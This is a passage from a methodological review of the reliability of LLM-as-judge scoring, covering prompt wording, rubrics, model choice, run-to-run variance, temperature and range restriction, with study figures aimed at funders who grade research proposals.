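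The prompt can also change which of two ideation systems looks better. When Sonnet 4.5 compared ideas from Opus 4.5 with its own, it preferred the Opus ideas in 38% of pairs under the reference prompt and in 67% when the prompt mentioned the reviewers. The OpenAI graders were steadier, shifting by at most 7 points in this comparison and a similar one. Part of any such shift is ordinary variation between runs, although each verdict combined six calls. A reported novelty gain of ten points for a new system would still be weak evidence of improvement without results from a second prompt.

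### The level of scores and their order

Some prompt changes mainly make a grader harsher. In *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review*, Qin, Jie and colleagues (2026) had the model DeepSeek-V3.2 rate 7,083 ICLR submissions from 2024 under ten prompts. One set of instructions told the model to be as selective as an area chair, who oversees the reviewers, and to choose the lower rating when undecided. With these instructions, the model's ratings exceeded the human ratings by an average of 0.20 points on a ten-point scale, down from 1.46. The rank correlation with the human ratings barely changed, from .377 to .387.

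Another prompt included past score patterns and an instruction to lower the first rating, usually by about one point. The model's average score then came within 0.05 points of the reviewers' average, but the rank correlation fell to .321. So a funder that adjusted its prompt until the averages matched could end up with a slightly worse ranking.

Two prompts can produce scores that correlate equally well with reviewers' scores but rank the papers differently. Two sets of scores can each correlate at .38 with the reviewers' and be uncorrelated with each other, because each can capture a different part of what the reviewers saw. The correlation between the two sets of model scores is therefore more informative for a funder that wants to know how much the prompt matters.

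### Simple and elaborate rubrics

If a one-sentence change can matter this much, a more carefully engineered rubric might seem to be the answer. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organization RAND, compared five ways of using a rubric:

- **Single rubric:** one call with the instructions, the task and a description of each score.
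- **Rewritten rubric:** a model first expands the rubric with an expert role, decision rules and examples.
- **Yes/no criteria:** a separate call checks each required element, and the results are added up.
- **Weighted subcriteria:** a model splits the rubric into smaller parts, and software tunes their weights on AI-written examples.
- **Optimized prompt:** software searches for the prompt with the lowest error on AI-written examples.

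The table gives the average distance between GPT-4.1's scores and the experts', adjusted for the length of each scale. Zero is a perfect match, and a dash means the researchers didn't apply that method to that task.

| Task | Single rubric | Rewritten rubric | Yes/no criteria | Weighted subcriteria | Optimized prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | .134 | .131 | — | .136 | .202 |
| Chatbot answers to harmful requests | .098 | .436 | — | .235 | .469 |
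| Answers to biology questions | .120 | .129 | .144 | — | .122 |
| AI agents' attempts to order DNA | .038 | .133 | .086 | — | .188 |

The single rubric was best or close to best on every task, but its differences from most other methods are within the margin of error on essays and biology answers. The report's headline result, a reduction in error of 9 to 25 percentage points, comes from a comparison with weaker models that also used a single rubric, so it mainly reflects the difference between models rather than between grading methods.

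Some of the elaborate methods may have failed for reasons unrelated to their complexity. The weighted subcriteria and the optimized prompts both relied on AI-written examples, which Dev and colleagues suspect were unlike the real answers. With the rewritten rubric, four of the five models had almost the same error on harmful requests (.436 or .437), which suggests that the rubric pushed them toward the same score. Simpler questions could also help smaller models. Yes/no criteria cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's error on biology answers from .263 to .155.

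None of the four tasks involved judging research quality, and the models were older ones without extended reasoning. Nobody can list in advance what would make a proposal original, the way an expert can list what a good answer to a biology question must contain. The results support starting with a single rubric and using a more complicated method only if tests show that it grades better, but they don't show that a single rubric would be accurate for proposals.

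### Rubrics written by models

Teams without a rubric often ask a model to write one. *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) tested this practice with a framework called GER-Eval. Five models each wrote rubrics for dialogue, chatbot answers to instructions, news summaries and summaries of biomedical papers. The rubrics typically had five to eight criteria. Most of the criteria were sensible and similar to those people had written for the same tasks.

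The researchers then had all five models apply the rubrics written by GPT-4o and Llama to the dialogues and the biomedical summaries. For dialogues, the models' scores agreed well under the Llama rubric, with intraclass correlations of .73 to .81 per criterion, and less evenly under the GPT-4o rubric (.40 to .78). For biomedical summaries, the correlation was no higher than .20 for any criterion in either rubric. It was .07 for accuracy with one rubric and .16 with the other, and zero for the use of terminology. A criterion such as "accuracy" can therefore seem clear even though each model applies it differently.

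The models also had trouble applying human-written rubrics to biomedical summaries. Without examples, their scores correlated with human scores at only −.09 to .30, compared with .77 to .81 for dialogue. A better-written rubric may therefore not help much if the grader lacks the knowledge to apply it. High consistency didn't rule out this problem. With its own rubric, GPT-4o gave biomedical summaries the same scores with and without examples 92% of the time, but with the human rubric, its scores correlated with human scores at .14 without examples and .30 with them.

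Of the four tasks, biomedical summaries come closest to research because grading them takes specialist knowledge. But a grader can check a summary against the paper it describes, which isn't possible with a proposal. The models also date from 2024, and newer ones may know enough biomedicine to do better.

### Do the criteria explain the verdict?

A rubric with several criteria seems to show how the grader reached its overall score. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, checked whether it does. Four models compared chatbot answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict in the same call. The researchers tried to predict each verdict $o_i$ from the five criterion scores $f_{ij}$:

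$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{5}\beta_j f_{ij} + \epsilon_i$$

Here $\beta_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $\epsilon_i$ is the part of the verdict that the criteria don't explain. A second version added squares and products of the scores, in case the criteria combined in a more complex way. Even in the better-fitting version, the criteria left 26% of the variance in verdicts unexplained for GPT-4o-mini, 45% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 52% to 61% for QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, the figure was 71% with reasoning and about 90% without it.

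A large unexplained share means the criterion scores don't explain the verdict well, but it doesn't prove the verdict is noise. The prompt told the models to consider how much each criterion should count for each question. If conciseness matters for one question and safety for another, an equation with fixed weights won't fully explain a reasonable verdict. A grader may also notice something important that no criterion covers.

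Scores on most of the criteria were closely correlated with each other, with rank correlations above .93. One explanation is a *halo effect*, in which an overall impression influences every separate score, so five high marks for a proposal may reflect a single favorable impression. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gives this as a reason to judge each criterion in its own call. When Feuer and colleagues tried that, the scores changed considerably but the ranking of the chatbots stayed the same.

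Combining the verdicts into a ranking hid all of this. The criteria explained at least 99.8% of the variance in the chatbots' final ratings, because combining many comparisons had evened out the disagreement within each one. An ideation system's win rate could look just as orderly even if the individual verdicts had little to do with the stated criteria. The experiment covered only chat answers and models that are now old, so the percentages may not hold for current graders of research. The test would be easy to repeat on any set of graded proposals.

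### What splitting quality into criteria gains and loses

*Prosa* (Malaquias, 2026) argues for splitting an overall score into pass/fail verdicts on single criteria, because each verdict is simpler and easier to reproduce than a score that combines many considerations. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for AI-written research reports, found that models matched human verdicts much better with yes/no criteria (an F1 of .72 to .76) than with three levels (.53 to .57). Part of the gap comes from the measure, since random guessing would score about .50 with two equally common labels and .33 with three.

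Graders can disagree even on simple criteria. In *Autorubric* (2026), two models gave the same verdict on 78.5% of individual criteria for research answers (kappa = .53).

The loss comes from whatever the criteria leave out. Suppose experts' view of a proposal is $Q = C + U$, where $C$ is the part that the criteria cover and $U$ is the rest, such as whether the question is worth asking. Let the two parts be unrelated, with a variance of 0.5 each. A grader that gives one overall score picks up both parts, but with an error variance of 1. Its reliability is 1/(1 + 1) = .50, and its correlation with the experts is √.50, or .71. A grader that adds up yes/no criteria picks up only $C$, with an error variance of just 0.1. Its reliability is 0.5/0.6, or .83, but its correlation with the experts is

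$$\frac{\sigma^2_C}{\sqrt{(\sigma^2_C+\sigma^2_e)(\sigma^2_C+\sigma^2_U)}} = \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{0.6 \times 1}} = .65$$

The checklist is much more consistent than the overall score but slightly less accurate, and averaging widens the gap in accuracy. The average of four overall scores with independent errors would correlate at .89 with the experts, while averaging any number of checklist scores could not raise the correlation above .71. The example assumes that the overall score reflects some of what the criteria miss. If it doesn't reflect whether a question is worth asking, splitting it into criteria loses nothing.

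Adding up criterion scores can also misrepresent how experts combine them. A proposal with 5 out of 5 on four criteria and 1 on soundness averages 4.2, but an expert who found a fatal flaw would reject it. A minimum score for soundness would solve this problem if the grader notices the flaw. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) reports a related result in school writing, where AI-written essays got higher totals than students' essays under a 100-point rubric. The study attributes this to what the rubric rewarded and doesn't conclude that the AI-written essays were better in every respect.

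Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether clearer criteria bring graders closer to people. They split existing rubrics into smaller criteria, found the ones on which five models disagreed most, and had another model rewrite them. On news summaries, agreement among the five models, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose by .069. Their agreement with experts, measured by Kendall's tau, changed by −.007 (95% interval −.037 to .021). On medical conversations and dialogue, neither kind of agreement clearly improved. Splitting the criteria without rewriting them slightly lowered agreement among the models on the summaries (from .577 to .556) and the medical conversations.

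Clarifying a criterion can lead models to agree on an interpretation that experts didn't intend. Han and Kim didn't use research proposals, where experts differ more in how they interpret the criteria. A later section covers how rubrics and examples affect the grading of AI safety proposals.

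## How much do scores depend on the model and the run?

In the most thorough experiment so far, models judged whether chatbot answers were safe. Changing the grading model altered verdicts more often than rerunning the same model did, and far more often than rephrasing the prompt did. No one seems to have published a generalizability study that tests every combination of prompt wording, model and run on research proposals or papers, so the measured shares of variance come from other kinds of work and may not carry over to research.

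### Verdicts on safety

Messing calls the method Total Evaluation Error because it counts the choice of wording, model and temperature as sources of error alongside the choice of test items. The main grading experiment used 36 prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark that covers hazards such as violent crime and self-harm. Four chatbots answered each prompt, and Messing dropped three refusals, leaving 141 answers. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged every answer safe or unsafe under five wordings and three temperatures, with eight runs of each combination, for a total of 50,760 calls that cost about $12.

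| Component | Share of variance | Share on the log-odds scale |
|---|---|---|
| Item × model | 44.2% | 87.0% |
| Run and residual | 28.5% | 1.8% |
| Item | 22.1% | 7.2% |
| Item × wording | 4.0% | 2.8% |
| All others | 1.2% | 1.2% |

The table leaves out general differences in severity between models and between temperatures, which Messing treats as fixed. Including them lowers the item-by-model share only to 43.9%, so the three models called almost the same proportion of answers safe, but they disagreed about which ones. The disagreements were over borderline cases, such as whether a chatbot had adequately refused a harmful request.

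For yes/no verdicts, variance converts easily into disagreement. If safe counts as 1 and unsafe as 0, the squared difference between two verdicts on the same answer is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. The rate of disagreement is therefore

$$P(X_1 \neq X_2) = E\left[(X_1 - X_2)^2\right] = 2\sigma^2_{\text{changed}}$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{changed}}$ adds up the components that differ between the two calls. With 94% of verdicts safe, the total variance is 0.94 × 0.06, or about 0.056. Two runs of the same set-up would then disagree on 2 × 0.056 × 0.285, or about 3%, of the answers. Rewording the prompt as well would raise this to just under 4%, while changing the model instead would raise it to about 8%.

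Such rare disagreement can make up 44% of the variance because nearly all the answers were judged safe, which makes the total variance small. If half of the answers had been unsafe, the total variance would have been 0.25, and the same amount of disagreement between models would have made up only about 10% of it.

The shares also depend on the scale. Messing repeated the analysis with log-odds, which stretch differences between probabilities near 0 or 1. A rise from 90% to 99% is 2.4 units in log-odds, while a rise from 50% to 59% is 0.36. On this scale, the item-by-model share doubles to 87%, and the run's share falls from 28.5% to 1.8%. The item-by-model interaction is the largest component on both scales, but the run's share has no single correct value.

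No single weak model caused the disagreement. When Messing dropped each model in turn, the item-by-model share stayed between 33% and 45%. In a further comparison, the share was 60.6% for three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) and 23.8% for the original three. The original three's share was about half what it had been in the main experiment, so the exact percentages are not stable.

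Messing wanted to estimate the overall rate of safe answers, but a funder must tell individual proposals apart. If proposals had the same variance components as these answers, a single call would have a generalizability coefficient of only about .22. Eight runs of one model would raise it to .30, and one run each of three models would raise it to .44.

### Confidence intervals that ignore the grader

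A team that reports the average score of $N$ items usually gives a 95% confidence interval of

$$\bar{X} \pm 1.96\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the scores. This interval allows for the possibility that other items would have scored differently, but not for the possibility that another model or wording would have.

Messing tested how much this matters by calculating such an interval for each of the 45 combinations of wording, model and temperature, and checking whether it contained the average over all 45. For the safety rate, it did 80% of the time instead of the intended 95%. In a second experiment, the same three models rated 150 political texts for conservatism from 1 to 5, and the usual interval contained the average only 49% of the time. Intervals that included the missing components contained it 93% of the time in both experiments.

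Adding items makes the problem worse, because the interval shrinks while the model's severity stays the same. In a simulation whose variances Messing chose to make the effect easy to see, the success rate fell from 45% with 20 items to 5% with 2,000.

As in Kishore's simulated data, using several models and wordings helps much more than repeating calls. For the safety rate, Messing projects that running each of three models once with each of three wordings would cut the standard error by 49% compared with one call per item. The full experiment, at 120 times the cost, would cut it by only another 3%. Averaging can also improve accuracy. In a test of whether texts about state institutions favored one country over another, single set-ups agreed with the majority of nine human raters 76% of the time on average, with a range of 66% to 84%. The average over models and temperatures agreed 80% of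 the time.

Variation that nobody measures also rewards people who try several options and report the best. If the options are equally good and their scores vary at random with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the best of $K$ will exceed the true value by an average of

$$E[\max(Z_1, \ldots, Z_K)]\,\sigma$$

where each $Z$ is a standard normal variable. For ten options this is about 1.54$\sigma$. Messing's simulation, which used variances from the political ratings, put the gain at 0.26 points on the five-point scale. Averaging over eight wordings with one model reduced it by only 12%, while five wordings with three models reduced it by 46%. Developers of an ideation system could get the same advantage without meaning to, by trying several graders and keeping the one that favors their system.

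### School essays and lessons

*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* also found large disagreement over individual items. Seven AI models and two trained people scored 120 texts by 30 students of Chinese. The models differed less in average strictness than the two people did, but they disagreed more about particular texts. For stories, this disagreement made up about 40% of the variance in the models' scores and 18% of the variance in the human scores. Two models' scores on the same task correlated at .54 on average, compared with .75 for the two people. Each model scored each text only once, so the 40% includes run-to-run variation. The models were also old, from ChatGPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

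Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, divided up errors instead of scores. They had models rate transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons and compared the ratings with estimates of how much each teacher's pupils had learned. With both measures standardized, the error for a rating $X$ and a learning gain $Y$ is

$$e = (X - Y)^2$$

The choice of model accounted for 7% of the variance in this error and the choice of prompt for 2%. Hardy and Kim conclude that switching models or prompts is unlikely to bring the ratings reliably closer to what pupils learn. The choice of model can still matter for a given lesson, because two interactions between the model and the transcript accounted for another 19% and 14%.

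These shares aren't comparable with Messing's. A rating one unit too high has the same squared error as a rating one unit too low, so two models can disagree without adding to the variance. The prompt's share is also very uncertain (95% interval 0 to 58%) because there were only three prompts.

### Research ideas and papers

*Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to splitting the variance in research scores into its sources. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 each scored the same 900 AI-written machine learning ideas from 1 to 10 on four criteria. The paper reports two intraclass correlations, one that counts differences in the models' severity as error ($A$) and one that doesn't ($C$). The share of variance due to the ideas is $A$, the share due to severity is $1 - A/C$, and the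 share due to the remaining disagreement is $A/C - A$.

| Criterion | $A$ | $C$ | Ideas | Severity | Remaining disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness | .212 | .395 | 21% | 46% | 32% |
| Feasibility | .574 | .616 | 57% | 7% | 36% |
| Significance | .103 | .479 | 10% | 78% | 11% |
| Clarity | .221 | .605 | 22% | 63% | 14% |
| Overall quality | .196 | .549 | 20% | 64% | 16% |

Unlike the safety graders, these models differed mainly in severity. On overall quality, severity accounted for about three times as much variance as the ideas did, so the same pass mark would be much harder to reach with some models than with others. Rankings would also be unreliable, because a coefficient of .549 means that almost half of the relevant variance is error. The prompt may have contributed to the differences in severity, because it described the scale only as poor (1–3), average (4–6) and excellent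 (7–10). The severity shares are rough estimates because they come from only three models.

Agreement was much better when three cheaper models from the same companies scored how novel each of 750 ideas was relative to eight supplied papers. The coefficient was .654, even with differences in severity counted as error. The specific comparison and the descriptions of all five score levels probably helped.

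How severely a model grades can also change between versions. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 judge the same 57 papers. The models' estimates of each paper's percentile correlated at .73, but their acceptance rates differed by 44 percentage points. On 183 randomly drawn submissions, a later version of Opus had an acceptance rate 52 points lower than an earlier version's, and it accepted no paper that the earlier version had rejected. Even when told that the acceptance rate was 30%, the two versions differed by 79 points in the share of papers they accepted. A funder that keeps the same pass mark after a model update could therefore reject most of the proposals it would have accepted before.

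Models from the same family still tend to agree more about which items are better. *APRES* (2026), which describes a system for revising and evaluating papers, found more agreement on acceptance within model families than between them. In a panel of five open-weight models, Anand found 2.17 times as much disagreement between families as within them, after removing differences in how the models used the scale. A funder that tests only two versions of the same model will therefore probably underestimate how much the ranking would change with another company's model.

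### Repeated runs and temperature

Run-to-run variation differs a lot between models. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), models reviewed the same ten papers ten times each. The standard deviation of a paper's rating was about 0.5 points for four of the models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but 1.24 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Averaging about six runs of Gemini 3.5 Flash would match the precision of one run of the steadier models.

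Overall results can be stable between runs while scores for individual papers change. *Review Arcade* (2026) ran four open-weight models three times on each paper. For 40.5% of the papers, the three scores were not all the same, and for 22.1% they were more than half a point apart. But the average error and the correlation with human ratings varied little between runs (standard deviations of about 0.02), because random errors on single papers largely cancel out. A funder that checks only whether the overall correlation is repeatable will miss variation that could decide an application.

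Lowering the temperature reduces this variation. A model picks each piece of text from a set of options, and the probability of option $k$ is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $z_k$ is the model's raw value for that option and $T$ is the temperature. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a proposal has a 55% chance of a 3 and a 45% chance of a 4. At 0.1, the chance of a 3 rises to 88%, and at zero the proposal always gets a 3. It is still nearly as likely to deserve a 4 in the model's own estimation, but repeated runs no longer reveal this.

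At a temperature of zero, averaging several runs would no longer separate close papers. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) gives an invented example in which four papers get mostly 3s, and only an occasional 4 or 2 puts their averages in the experts' order. Setting the temperature to zero would probably remove those 4s and 2s.

Kishore points out that a temperature of zero also does nothing about variance due to wording or model. Messing adds that when a model writes out its reasoning before scoring, always choosing the most likely word commits it to one line of argument, though others might have led to a different score. Runs can still differ at a temperature of zero. Messing cites research in which differences in computing infrastructure alone shifted results by up to nine percentage points.

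Caching can completely hide run-to-run variation in scores. When Anand first repeated calls, the service returned a saved copy of the earlier response for 99.8% of the repeats. The run variance appeared to be zero until Anand checked the response identifiers.

### Why wording matters more in some studies

Wording accounted for less than 5% of the variance in Messing's safety experiment, which corresponds to extra disagreement on fewer than one answer in 200. But changing the prompt reversed more than half of GPT-5.4's verdicts in the novelty experiment by Sternlicht and colleagues.

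The most likely reason is that the two experiments varied different things. Messing had a model rephrase one instruction without changing the task, and calls the estimate a lower bound because such paraphrases may be more alike than prompts that different researchers would write. Kishore likewise warns that near-identical paraphrases hide error caused by wording. Sternlicht and colleagues removed definitions and warnings, or told the grader what reviewers had decided, which changes the information in the prompt as well as the wording.

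In *PRISM*, which extracted flaws from peer reviews, paraphrasing the prompts made no more difference than running the same prompts again. The lists from paraphrased prompts overlapped with the original ones by 0.75, while lists from two runs of the original prompts overlapped by 0.68. But in *Review Arcade*, which compared several reviewing prompts, changing the prompt shifted a model's average error by up to about 0.25 points, more than ten times as much as a new run did.

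The two figures also summarize different things. The variance component averages over all the wordings and models, whereas the reversal of more than half the verdicts comes from the most sensitive model and the two prompts whose effects on it differed most.

Sternlicht and colleagues found the reversals with pairwise grading, but pairwise grading alone doesn't seem to make wording important. When Messing had the three models compare political texts in pairs, the interaction between item and wording accounted for 3.7% of the variance, compared with 2.8% for ratings from 1 to 5. The choice of model mattered far more in pairs. Its general effect and its interaction with the item accounted for about half of the variance, up from about 15% for ratings. Depending on the set-up, Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the first option 55% to 71% of the time, while Claude Haiku 4.5 chose it only 5% to 15% of the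 time. The two formats also asked somewhat different questions, which may explain part of the increase.

Anand found the opposite effect of format when comparing chatbots' overall performance. With pairwise grading in both orders, graders' disagreement over which chatbots were better nearly disappeared, and the maximum generalizability coefficient for one grader rose to .986. Chatbots still won 8.6 percentage points more often when their answer came first. Anand's result is for averages over many questions, where a grader's odd preferences on single questions cancel out, while Messing's is for single pairs. Pairwise grading with one model may therefore be adequate for comparing two ideation systems but unreliable for choosing between two proposals.

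The difficulty of the judgment probably matters too. A small shift in the standard changes only the verdicts that were already close, and most of the safety answers were clearly safe. Judging the novelty of plausible research ideas offers no such clear cases, and the verdict depends on how the prompt defines "new". But difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because the models also disagreed about the political texts, and paraphrasing still had little effect on those scores. Testing pure paraphrases on the novelty pairs would separate the two explanations, but no one appears to have done this. Until someone does, a small wording component from five paraphrases is weak evidence that prompts written independently by two funders would lead to the same decisions.

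## How much does reliability depend on the work being graded?

A grader can have a generalizability coefficient of .74 on one set of proposals and .41 on another without making larger errors on the second. The coefficient compares the grader's error with the differences between proposals, so it falls when the proposals are similar in quality. A funder therefore can't assume that a published figure will hold for its own applications. The errors can also change with the kind of work. In a study of legal writing, a model grader passed a test for replacing a human reviewer when people had written the answers, but failed it when AI had written them.

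### Screening out weak proposals

In Kishore's simulated scores, the variance between items was 1.089 and the relative error variance of a single call was 0.386. Suppose a funder screens out weak proposals before using such a grader, and the variance among the remaining proposals is a quarter of what it was, or 0.272. If the error stays the same, the coefficient falls from .74 to

$$\frac{0.272}{0.272+0.386} = .41$$

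This effect is called *range restriction*. The typical error is still √0.386, or 0.62 points, but the standard deviation of the universe scores has fallen from 1.04 points to 0.52, so the error is now larger than the differences the grader has to detect. In general, if a fraction $f$ of the variance between items remains, a coefficient of $R$ becomes

$$R' = \frac{fR}{fR + 1 - R}$$

It takes strict screening to remove three-quarters of the variance. If universe scores follow a bell curve, the funder would have to keep only the best 27% of proposals and choose them without error. Real reviewers let some weaker proposals through. If the average of three reviewers has a reliability of .61, as Erosheva and colleagues estimated for NIH, keeping the top 27% would leave about 54% of the variance and a coefficient of about .60. (This assumes that the reviewers and the grader measure the same quality.)

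Erosheva and colleagues also studied 72 biomedical applications that the American Institute of Biological Sciences had reviewed. The intraclass correlation for one reviewer was .37 across all 72, but their variance estimates for the best 55 imply a correlation of about .04. For the best two-thirds, the estimate was zero, as in the NIH data. The way the applications were selected exaggerates this drop. For the weakest half, the estimate was above zero in both data sets. A grader that looks useless on a shortlist might therefore still be good at first-round screening.

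Using the formula in reverse, to estimate from a shortlist how reliable a grader would be on all applications, is risky. The formula assumes that errors are equally large for weak and strong proposals, but these reviewers disagreed most about middling ones. The shortlist estimate may also be wrong, because estimating the variance between items means subtracting noise. With only two or three scores per item, the result can easily be zero or negative even when the items differ, and then no formula can recover the reliability for the full range.

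### Mixed pools and close choices

A very mixed set of items can make a grader look better than it will be in use. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, GPT-5 scored four chatbot answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated at .47 with the reference labels overall, but at only .27 among answers to the same prompt. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in its scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. The contribution from telling apart answers to the same prompt was therefore

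$$\sqrt{(1-.74)(1-.81)} \times .27 = .06$$

and the other .41 came from knowing which prompts tended to get better answers. Picking the highest-scoring answer to each prompt achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have. An ideation system that generates several proposals for one research question and keeps the best faces the same kind of choice, so a correlation from a pool of many topics could be misleading.

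The test questions similarly affect reliability when a team compares whole chatbots. Anand used the same nine graders on two sets of chatbot questions and found a ceiling of .60 on MT-Bench and .79 on Arena-Hard. With 30 questions, reaching a coefficient of .80 would take 25 graders on MT-Bench and two on Arena-Hard.

There is some evidence that models have difficulty distinguishing the best research papers from other good ones. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026), three models rated 300 ICLR submissions. Human ratings distinguished papers accepted for talks from those accepted for posters, but none of the models' ratings did. The comparison favors the human reviewers, because their ratings probably influenced which papers got talks.

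Checklists have a further problem with strong work, which Stanford AIMS Lab explains for benchmarks. Suppose a proposal of quality $q$ has a probability $P_j$ of passing criterion $j$. The reliability at that level of quality is

$$\rho(q) = 1 - \frac{1}{I(q)\,\sigma^2_q} \qquad\text{with}\qquad I(q) = \sum_j P_j(1-P_j)$$

where $\sigma^2_q$ is the variance in quality, measured in log-odds. Take ten equally hard criteria and a variance of 4. For a proposal with a 50% chance of passing each criterion, the reliability is .90. For one with a 95% chance, it is .47, because nearly all such proposals pass nearly everything. Harder criteria would help a funder more here than extra runs.

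### A statistic that describes the items

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows that a property of the items can easily be mistaken for a property of the grader. Zhu built 210 short answers to 15 science questions, each question with its own checklist of ten facts. Because Zhu chose which facts to put into each answer, the gold labels contained no errors. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether each fact was present and returned usable verdicts for 180 answers. It was wrong on 4.72% of the verdicts, almost always because it marked an absent fact as present.

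The first statistic that Zhu examined is KR-20, a measure of internal consistency that Kuder and Richardson published in 1937. For $K$ yes/no criteria,

$$\text{KR-20} = \frac{K}{K-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)}{s^2}\right)$$

where $p_j$ is the share of answers that pass criterion $j$ and $s^2$ is the variance of the total scores. It is high when answers that pass one criterion tend to pass the others too. It needs only one set of verdicts and no gold labels, which makes it tempting for teams that have no experts to consult.

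KR-20 was .5223 for Haiku's verdicts and .5231 for the gold labels, which a perfect grader would reproduce. A KR-20 of .52 therefore doesn't show that the grader was poor. The two values are this close partly by coincidence. Random errors at the same rates would have lowered KR-20 to .470 on average, but Haiku's errors were concentrated in certain answers and questions, which brought it back up to .5223.

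Zhu then simulated answer sets with different spreads of quality and graders with different error rates. With a spread of 0, every answer has a 50% chance of containing each fact. With a spread of 0.8, the chance ranges from 10% for the weakest answers to 90% for the strongest.

| Spread | No errors | 4.72% errors | 10% errors | 20% errors | 30% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | .00 | .01 | −.01 | .02 | .00 |
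| 0.4 | .37 | .32 | .25 | .17 | .05 |
| 0.6 | .58 | .52 | .45 | .33 | .17 |
| 0.8 | .72 | .68 | .61 | .46 | .27 |

At Haiku's error rate, KR-20 rises from .01 to .68 when only the set of answers being graded changes. A grader that is wrong 20% of the time on a varied set gets about the same KR-20 as one that is wrong 10% of the time on a less varied set. When all the answers are equally good, even a perfect grader gets a KR-20 of zero, because the total scores differ only by chance.

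Two statistics for pass marks have related problems. $\Phi(\lambda)$, the dependability coefficient for a particular pass mark, compares squared distances from that mark and does not measure the share of correct decisions. With a pass mark of five facts, it was .60 for Haiku, although 92.8% of Haiku's pass/fail decisions were correct, and .54 for the gold labels. Livingston–Lewis accuracy estimates how often a decision matches the one that a much longer checklist would give. It was .81 for Haiku and only .78 for the gold labels, because it counts the choice of these ten facts as a source of error.

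Zhu's remedy is to compute every such statistic on the gold labels as well and report the two figures together. If they are close, the statistic says little about the grader. Zhu also matches each question to a suitable statistic, as summarized here:

| Question | Suitable statistic | Requires | Misleading substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often is the grader's pass or fail correct? | Accuracy against gold labels | Gold labels | $\Phi(\lambda)$ or Livingston–Lewis accuracy |
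| Where does the grader make mistakes, and in which direction? | Wrong acceptances and rejections for each criterion | Gold labels | One coefficient for the whole rubric |
| Do decisions depend on the prompt wording? | Variance components for wording | Several wordings | Agreement between repeated runs |
| Do the criteria rank the items consistently? | KR-20 | One set of verdicts | KR-20 read as a property of the grader |
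| Would a pass survive a different sample of criteria? | Livingston–Lewis accuracy and consistency | One set of verdicts | Accuracy against gold labels |

A team with gold labels learns most from the error rates. Haiku accepted 10.4% of the missing facts and rejected 0.1% of those present. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so the team would know which lines to rewrite. For research proposals, the labels would come from experts, who also make mistakes. The second figure would then show how the experts' verdicts fare on the same proposals, which is still a useful comparison.

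Without gold labels, a team can vary the wording, but three wordings are too few for a precise result. In Zhu's simulation of a grader whose dependability averaged .865, most single studies gave estimates between .67 and .99. Even a precise coefficient would depend on how much the items vary, so Zhu criticizes *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* for treating a reliability below .7 as a sign that a model lacks the basic ability to grade. A low coefficient is still a reason to doubt the ranking of the items at hand, but it doesn't show how the grader would do on a more varied set.

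Zhu tested only one grader on 13 usable questions. The answers repeated the checklist's sentences word for word, so they were much easier to grade than research. The argument about spread follows from the formulas, so it doesn't depend on these details.

### From human-written to AI-written work

Range restriction lowers a coefficient without changing the grader's error, but grading a new kind of work can change the error too. Ideation systems use graders on AI-written proposals, whereas much of the evidence about graders comes from papers and applications written by people. In the novelty experiment described earlier, GPT-5.4 seemed fairly steady when comparing two human ideas, but not when one of the two was AI-written.

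*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) compared human-written and AI-written answers to 15 German law exam cases. Each case had one answer by a person working unaided, one by a person with AI help and one by a model. Three of the five reviewers graded each of the 45 answers without knowing who had written it. Six model graders used the same 100-point rubric. A model grader passes the study's replacement test if it could stand in for at least half of the five reviewers without a meaningful loss of agreement with the others. The table follows the study in treating answers written with AI help as human-written.

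| Grader | Replaceable reviewers, human-written | Replaceable reviewers, AI-written | Points above reviewers, human-written | Points above reviewers, AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | −2.1 | 1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.6 | 6.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 6.8 | 18.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 2.1 | 5.8 |
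| Qwen3.5-397B | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 8.7 | 16.7 |

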